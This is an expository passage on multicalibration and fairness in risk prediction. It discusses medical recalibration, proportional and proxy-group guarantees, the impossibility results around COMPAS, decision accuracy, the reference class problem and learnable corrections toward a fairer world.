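Hundreds of models at Meta now use MCGrad, and together they make more than a million predictions per second. So Hullman's complaint no longer holds about whether these methods can work in practice. It still applies to fairness, because Tax and colleagues' production figures cover overall calibration and accuracy, with no results for particular groups of people. They also found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection. Engineers can use MCGrad without deciding this, but anyone checking whether a live model is fair to a particular group still has to decide.

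### Patients in new places

Medical studies have looked at groups more directly. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted a recalibration algorithm to subgroups of patients and tested it on the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard formula for the risk of heart attack and stroke. A formula developed on one population may be miscalibrated on another, which leaves more to correct than in a model newly trained on local data.

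Barda and Reingold later studied together what happens when the population changes after the correction. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025), Kapash, Barda and colleagues trained models on real patient data and corrected them for groups that combined features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They then tested the models on patients from a different place and time and, in a second experiment, on a population changed by migration. On average, the correction reduced the groups' mean error by 71.8% and the variance of the error by 70.7% in the new populations.

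This is encouraging, since a hospital rarely uses a model on exactly the population that produced its training data. But Kapash and colleagues used multiaccuracy, a weaker standard than multicalibration, and tested only the group averages that it corrects, so a group's sickest members could still get scores too low for them. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad could make predictions worse after some changes in the population.

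### Relative errors in low-risk groups

La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022) objected in *Proportional Multicalibration* that multicalibration permits larger relative errors for low-risk groups. An error of 0.05 is 10% of a true rate of 0.5 but 50% of a true rate of 0.1. Suppose patients from two groups all score 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the true rate could be 0.05 in one group and 0.15 in the other, three times as high. Doctors who noticed this might distrust the scores for one of the groups. At a score of 0.9, the same tolerance allows rates of 0.85 and 0.95, which differ by only 12%.

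Their alternative requires the gap between a group's average outcome and its score to be at most a fraction α of the average outcome. With α = 0.1, patients who score 0.1 must have a true rate between about 0.091 and 0.111. The true rates of two groups with the same score can then differ by at most about 22%, whatever the score is. The algorithm differs from the original only in when it corrects a group's scores, which it does whenever the gap exceeds α times the observed rate.

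In *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) corrected predictions of which emergency department patients a hospital would admit. They found that the correction helped control several measures of calibration across intersecting groups, with "virtually no cost" in classification performance.

The stricter standard needs more data where the risk is low. Reducing the standard error of an observed rate to 10% of the rate takes about 100 people if the rate is 0.5 and about 900 if it is 0.1. This requirement becomes impossible to meet as the rate approaches zero, so the algorithm skips any set of patients whose observed rate is below a chosen minimum. The algorithm therefore gives no protection to patients at the lowest risk, for whom relative errors can be largest.

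Whether relative error is the right measure also depends on how the scores are used. If a hospital plans its beds from scores that are off by 0.05, it will be wrong by 50 beds per 1,000 patients, whether the true rate is 0.1 or 0.5.

### When group membership is missing

All these corrections assume that the data record who belongs to which group, or at least the features that define the group. Hospitals and lenders often lack this information because of privacy law or because nobody collected it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) examines what can still be guaranteed when a separate model, the proxy, predicts membership from other features. The proxy is trained on data that do include group membership.

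Their main result limits how much a proxy's mistakes can change a group's measured error. Like the multicalibration error ε, this measure counts non-members as zero. If the proxy is wrong about 4% of people, the measured error can change by at most 0.04, so if the error for the guessed group is 0.03, the error for the real group is at most 0.07. The bound is tighter if the model's mean squared error is lower than the proxy's error rate, but this seldom happens when outcomes are hard to predict.

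Bharti and colleagues then corrected models for the guessed groups and checked how far the bound fell. For a decision tree that predicted income without data on race, it fell from 0.21 to 0.13. For one that predicted public health insurance without data on sex, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09, partly because records of having recently given birth made sex easier to guess. On 127,118 chest X-rays with neither race nor sex recorded, it fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Two other X-ray models were better calibrated from the start, with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and correction made almost no difference.

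These guarantees mean little for small minorities. Because non-members count as zero, a group that makes up 5% of the population can never have an error above 0.05 on this measure, even if its scores are as wrong as possible. A bound of 0.13 holds automatically for any group below 13% of the population. The proxy's error rate can be misleading in the same way, since a proxy that never identified anyone as a member of a 5% group would be wrong about only 5% of people. The bound would have to be 0.0025 to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 within such a group. Unless the model's own predictions were almost perfect, the proxy could then misclassify no more than one person in 400.

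## Whether calibrated scores are fair

Even if a lender has plenty of data, knows which groups its applicants belong to and produces multicalibrated scores, people can still object to the scores or to how the lender uses them. The best-known objection is that accurate scores lead to different error rates in different groups.

### Equal error rates

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

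Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, and that the second makes some version of the first unavoidable. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV the share of its high-risk members who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders without one. Then

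FPR = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different reoffense rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of defendants labeled high-risk reoffend and the tool labels 40% of reoffenders low-risk. The false positive rate is then about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

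This equation applies to a single cut-off between high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration itself. They considered two "balance" conditions: people who turn out to have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out not to have it. Call these averages x and y. In a calibrated group the average score equals r, so

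r × x + (1 − r) × y = r, which gives y = (1 − x) × r/(1 − r)

If r differs between the groups while x and y do not, this can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, so that every prediction is certain and correct. Calibration and balance are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if all the conditions hold approximately, so must one of these two exceptions. The result applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement, and to multicalibration when both groups are in C.

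Hébert-Johnson and colleagues responded by questioning whether unequal error rates are a sign of discrimination. They imagine an algorithm that predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days, a year in advance. It gives every day in city A a 0.8 chance of rain and every day in city B a 0.2 chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as accurate as anyone could hope. But the average forecast was 0.8 for A's dry days and 0.2 for B's, which violates balance. The mayor of A complains that the city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's, and that the pessimistic forecast drove tourists away.

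Nobody could have picked out A's dry days in advance, so the forecaster could have satisfied the mayor only by giving both cities the same average forecast. Any such forecast would have been off by at least 0.3 in one city. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject the mayor's complaint for the same reason they do not let auditors pick groups after seeing the outcomes.

Their medical example is more realistic. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company that lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would misinform them. Multicalibration requires the company to predict accurately within both populations, even if this means more false positives among Ashkenazi customers.

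The rain example is less persuasive when the difference in rates results from injustice. City A's rain does not, but members of a disadvantaged group may repay fewer loans because past discrimination lowered their salaries. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that preferential treatment may be right in such cases, and that someone could deliberately choose a balance condition because it departs from the true probabilities. They call this "corrective discrimination" and suggest applying such corrections to scores that are already multicalibrated.

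Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, including Reingold, developed this idea in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022). They train one predictor before choosing the loss function or the constraint on decisions. The constraint might be a limited budget, equal acceptance rates (statistical parity), or equal acceptance rates among people who would repay (equal opportunity).

Suppose a lender can make 90 loans and has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants score 0.9 and 40 score 0.5. In group B, 30 score 0.9 and 70 score 0.5. Without a fairness constraint, the lender gives all 90 loans to people who score 0.9 and expects 81 repayments. If it must accept both groups at the same rate, it makes 45 loans in each, so 15 go to members of B who score 0.5, and it expects 75 repayments. The lender can use the scores to work out how to meet the constraint and that doing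 so means six fewer expected repayments, but only if the scores are accurate within each group.

Hu and colleagues proved that this approach works for statistical parity and equal opportunity with a broad class of convex losses. The resulting decisions are almost as good as those of the best rule in a benchmark class that meets the same constraint. The designer must know during training which groups the constraint will cover, because the scores have to be multicalibrated within each of them. Some more complicated constraints require a stronger version of multicalibration.

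A constraint on group averages can also be abused. A lender could equalise acceptance rates by lending to the members of a disadvantaged group who are least likely to repay, which would harm those borrowers and deny loans to qualified members. Hu and colleagues show that suitable loss functions discourage this by favouring decisions that follow the order of scores within each group.

None of these results determines when a correction is justified. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents an equation relating fairness measures to accuracy and differences in base rates. The paper likewise says that the equation describes the trade-off but does not determine which allocation of unfairness is ethically appropriate.

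### From scores to decisions

A lender could reject equal error rates as a goal and still want each group to get as many loans as its true probabilities, p*, warrant. *Accuracy vs. Accuracy* (Amit, Reingold and Rothblum, 2025) calls this decision accuracy. It requires a group's acceptance rate to be close to the rate the lender's decision rule would produce if applied to p*. Unlike equal error rates, this goal does not conflict with the true probabilities, since p* meets it by definition.

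Multicalibrated scores can lead a lender to reject applicants whose true probability of repaying would qualify them for a loan. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, but no efficient test can tell them apart. A calibrated model gives everyone a score of 0.5. If the lender requires 0.95, it rejects all 1,000, including the 500 who are certain to repay.

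The lender may not know this has happened. If everyone in the group really had a probability of 0.5, the data would look the same, and rejecting them all would be correct under the lender's rule. Amit and colleagues therefore consider training data with richer labels, such as an expert's estimate of each past applicant's probability of repaying. An expert may know things that the recorded features leave out, but can also be biased.

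A lender could learn from richer labels that half of the group should get loans, but the labels would not let it identify that half among new applicants. If the lender gave a random half a score of 1 and the rest 0, the acceptance rate would be correct, but only half of those scored 1 would repay, so the scores would no longer be calibrated.

Amit and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. Their theorem rests on a standard assumption in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers decision rules in which the chance of acceptance changes gradually with the score but is far from a straight-line (affine) function of it. One example is a softened version of the lender's cut-off, in which the chance of acceptance rises from 0 to 1 between scores of 0.9 and 1. For every such rule, there is some pattern of data from which no efficient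 algorithm can learn scores that are both calibrated and decision-accurate, even with rich labels and a single group.

The proof generalises the loan example. It uses a population of two types of people whom no efficient algorithm can tell apart, so a calibrated model must give everyone the average of the two types' probabilities. Applying a curved rule to that average gives a different result from applying it to each type and then averaging. With an affine rule the two results are the same, and multiaccuracy is enough for decision accuracy. For example, if the lender accepted each applicant with a probability equal to their score, it would accept about half the group, as it should.

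Someone using a multicalibrated model can therefore either apply the rule that minimises expected loss directly to the scores, or draw a random outcome for each person according to their score and apply the rule to that outcome. In the loan example, the first option rejects everyone, while the second accepts about 500 people, of whom about 250 will default.

The second option can be expensive. A cut-off of 0.95 makes sense if a default costs 19 times as much as a repaid loan earns. Lending to 500 random members of the group then earns 250 units and loses 4,750, while rejecting everyone loses nothing. Amit and colleagues proved that for essentially any loss function of interest, there are data on which every efficient method with the right acceptance rate does worse than treating everyone the same. They also point out that defaults and unnecessary treatments harm borrowers and patients as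 well as institutions, so minimising loss can itself be a fairness goal.

Random acceptance has no obvious beneficiary in this case. It would raise the chance of a loan from zero to one half for qualified applicants, but also for those certain to default. The option is more attractive where mistaken acceptances do little harm and a group would otherwise be shut out entirely. The theorem also describes the worst case. If some simple rule can partly separate the two types, adding the groups it defines to C will bring the scores closer to the truth and reduce the conflict.

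### What a score means

People often defend calibration by arguing that it gives a score the same meaning for everyone, so a judge can read a risk score of 0.8 the same way whatever the defendant's race. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this is a mistake, because real people belong to many groups at once.

In one of Hu's examples, everyone has a score of 8 out of 10, meaning a probability of 80%. The table gives the actual rate of the outcome in eight groups of equal size.

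| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two, since the average rate in all of these groups is 80%. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her probability seems to be 80% if we consider only her race or her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not show that race is the right class for judging Emily, and other facts about her, such as a disability, could change the estimate again.

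Multicalibration seems designed for this problem, since it covers many overlapping groups, but how much it helps depends on which groups are in C. Suppose C contains the groups defined by race, by age and by sex, but not their combinations, and the tolerance is 0.05. Scores of 0.925 for all men and 0.675 for all women would satisfy multicalibration. Among women, for instance, the rate is 70% for black women and 65% for white women, both within 0.05 of their score. Emily's score is now close to 70%, but black women aged 35 have a rate of 80%, so their scores are 0.125 too low. Adding every combination of the three features to C would fix this, but the same problem would then arise with a fourth feature.

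Hu argues that multicalibration helps only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem. An imperfect predictor is still miscalibrated on some group, so the problem remains.

The inventors of multicalibration do not claim otherwise. Their guarantee concerns averages within the groups in C and gives no assurance about Emily in particular. Hu's argument therefore refutes a popular interpretation of calibrated scores more than it refutes multicalibration. A judge who learns that a defendant belongs to any one group in C still has little reason to read a multicalibrated score differently. Hu considers assurances about group averages "cold comfort" to the individuals being scored, but leaves open whether calibration has some other connection to fairness.

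The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes predictions about many people. Hu cites 2023 work by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, who found a way to reconcile conflicting models. Suppose a hospital has two models that both pass every check it has thought of, but for 1,000 of its 10,000 patients one gives a risk of 0.7 and the other 0.5. The hospital can test both models on these patients as a new group. Their actual rate cannot be both 0.7 and 0.5, so at least one model is off by 0.1 or more. If the rate is 0.6, changing these scores to 0.6 lowers each model's mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. The hospital can repeat this whenever the models disagree about many patients. Each correction lowers the error of at least one model, so the process ends with two models that rarely differ by much.

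A hospital with enough data therefore does not have to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported models that give many patients different scores. The problem remains for a single patient, because nobody can observe one person's probability and compare it with a score. Agreement between models also does not show that they are right about individuals. In the loan example with two indistinguishable types, two models could both give every applicant a score of 0.5, although each applicant's true probability is 0 or 1.

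### Unjust data

In all these arguments p* is the standard of accuracy, but p* describes the world as it is. A talented woman may be less likely to succeed at a news organisation that is hostile to women than at one that supports them. A model that gives her a low score is accurate, so multicalibration would not change the score, and an employer who relies on it passes the effects of the hostility on to her.

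Hébert-Johnson and colleagues named "unfair" data as the most important part of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address. They also accepted a criticism by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues that no test based only on predictions, outcomes and recorded features can detect every kind of discrimination, because such tests ignore what caused the outcomes.

Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, asked whether a model could instead predict what would happen in a better world. Someone first specifies a correction, a rule that converts each person's real probability, p*, into the probability they would have in that world. The aim is to learn scores that are multicalibrated with respect to these corrected probabilities. This sounds impossible, since there are no data from the better world and nobody knows p* even in this one.

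Dwork and colleagues proved that it is possible for exactly those corrections that are robust to random instantiation. Random instantiation replaces each person's probability in p* with 1 or 0 by flipping a coin weighted by that probability. A correction is robust if applying it after the coin flips gives, on average, about the same corrected probabilities as applying it directly to p*.

Adding 0.2 to the probability of every member of a group, with a maximum of 1, fails this test. If everyone in the group has a probability of 0.5, the corrected average is 0.7. After the coin flips, half of them have a probability of 0 and half have 1. The correction turns these into 0.2 and 1, so the average is 0.6. Data on outcomes look the same in both situations, so no algorithm can determine which average to aim for.

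A correction that equalises two groups' average probabilities passes the robustness test. Suppose the average is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The correction leaves A alone and changes each probability p in B to 1/3 + (2/3) × p, which raises B's average to 0.6. If coin flips first turn each p into 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the correction changes the ones to 1 and the zeros to 1/3. About 40% of B are ones, so the average is still 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. A correction that applies a fixed formula to each person's probability is robust only if the formula is close to a straight line, the same property that made decision rules compatible with calibration.

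This also suggests a way to learn the corrected scores. Out of 1,000 past borrowers in group B, 400 repaid and 600 defaulted. The lender picks a third of the defaulters at random and relabels them as having repaid, so 600 borrowers are now labeled as repaid. It can then run an ordinary multicalibration algorithm on the new labels without knowing p*.

Correcting probabilities so that they satisfy balance does not pass the test. Suppose everyone in one group has a probability of 0.8 and everyone in another has 0.2. Balance for people with a positive outcome requires raising the second group's probabilities to 0.8. But after the coin flips, everyone with a positive outcome has a probability of 1 in both groups. Balance already holds, so the correction changes nothing and the second group's average stays at 0.2. This is consistent with the result of Hu and colleagues on equal opportunity, because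 a lender can check from past outcomes whether its decisions give equal acceptance rates to people who repay, but it cannot learn which probabilities people would have in a world that satisfied balance.

The condition shows which corrections are learnable, but people still have to decide which better world to aim for. Learnable corrections also cannot add information missing from the data. If the recorded features do not distinguish a group's qualified members from the rest, a correction can raise the whole group's scores but cannot identify who is qualified.

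Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, holds that an algorithm's real-world effects are a better test of it than accuracy scores or fairness metrics. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green said that systems can meet such metrics and still fail because their users misunderstand the information or do not want it. His concern is about relying on technical measures in general, not about multicalibration specifically.
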